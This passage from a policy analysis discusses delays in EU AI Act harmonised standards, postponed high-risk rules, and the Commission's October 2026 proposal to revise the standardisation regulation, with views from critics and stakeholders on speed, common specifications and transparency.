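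The Commission cannot currently use this route for model evaluation. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. No standards body could therefore have refused a request or missed a deadline.

The standards bodies had missed two deadlines for high-risk systems, but the Commission still did not write common specifications itself. Officials told members of the European Parliament that they lacked the time and resources to do so, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (2025). The Commission later planned non-binding guidelines as a stopgap, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Legislators eventually postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027, and those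 for AI in regulated products until August 2028.

Postponing the rules gives the drafters more time but leaves people without the law's protection for longer. If the standards are still missing when the rules apply, some companies will also have extra costs. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may normally check its own compliance if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications, but it must hire an outside assessor if neither exists.

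### The October 2026 proposal

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standardisation since 2012. Slow standard-setting was a major reason. The Commission lists it among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) writes that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology and welcomed the proposal.

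The main changes, as described in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), are:

- clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests
- common specifications as a "targeted fallback"
- more use of technical specifications from outside the European system
- interim documents that companies could use to support compliance while the full standard is unfinished
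- free public access to standards developed under EU law

The Commission estimates that its measures for faster drafting would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. That is a large improvement for most industries but may do little for AI evaluation. The length of hacking task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, according to the slower of the British institute's two estimates. If that continued, it would double about ten times in the four years it took to write a standard. Interim documents would therefore probably help evaluators more than faster drafting would, but they would also give companies legal support for methods that had received less scrutiny.

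The Commission could also send requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the three official European organisations. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek open-technology organisation, points out that many of the most important computing standards come from bodies without official recognition. Under the proposal, all these organisations would have to publish a list of the stakeholders who worked on each standard. This would address part of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint that outsiders can't tell who writes the AI standards. Free access would also help, because researchers need to read an official test to find its faults.

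Critics worry that common specifications will become a parallel system. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ wants them kept as a last resort and warns that a separate EU bill, Omnibus IV, has a different procedure for adopting them. Before the proposal appeared, the Swedish trade board, Kommerskollegium, similarly argued in *Common Specifications* that extending the use of such specifications ahead of the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

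Others fear that faster procedures will reduce participation. The consumer organisation ANEC supports timely standards but says that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. People have already argued about this over the AI standards. When CEN and CENELEC gave six delayed drafts to a small group in 2025, they called the measures exceptional and temporary and kept the public enquiry. The law firm CMS reports that supporters thought the measures balanced urgency and transparency, while some of the drafters thought the faster process would seriously harm standardisation.

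The fast track was supposed to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, but by late October only the quality management standard had appeared. The new regulation can't help meet that deadline, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it.
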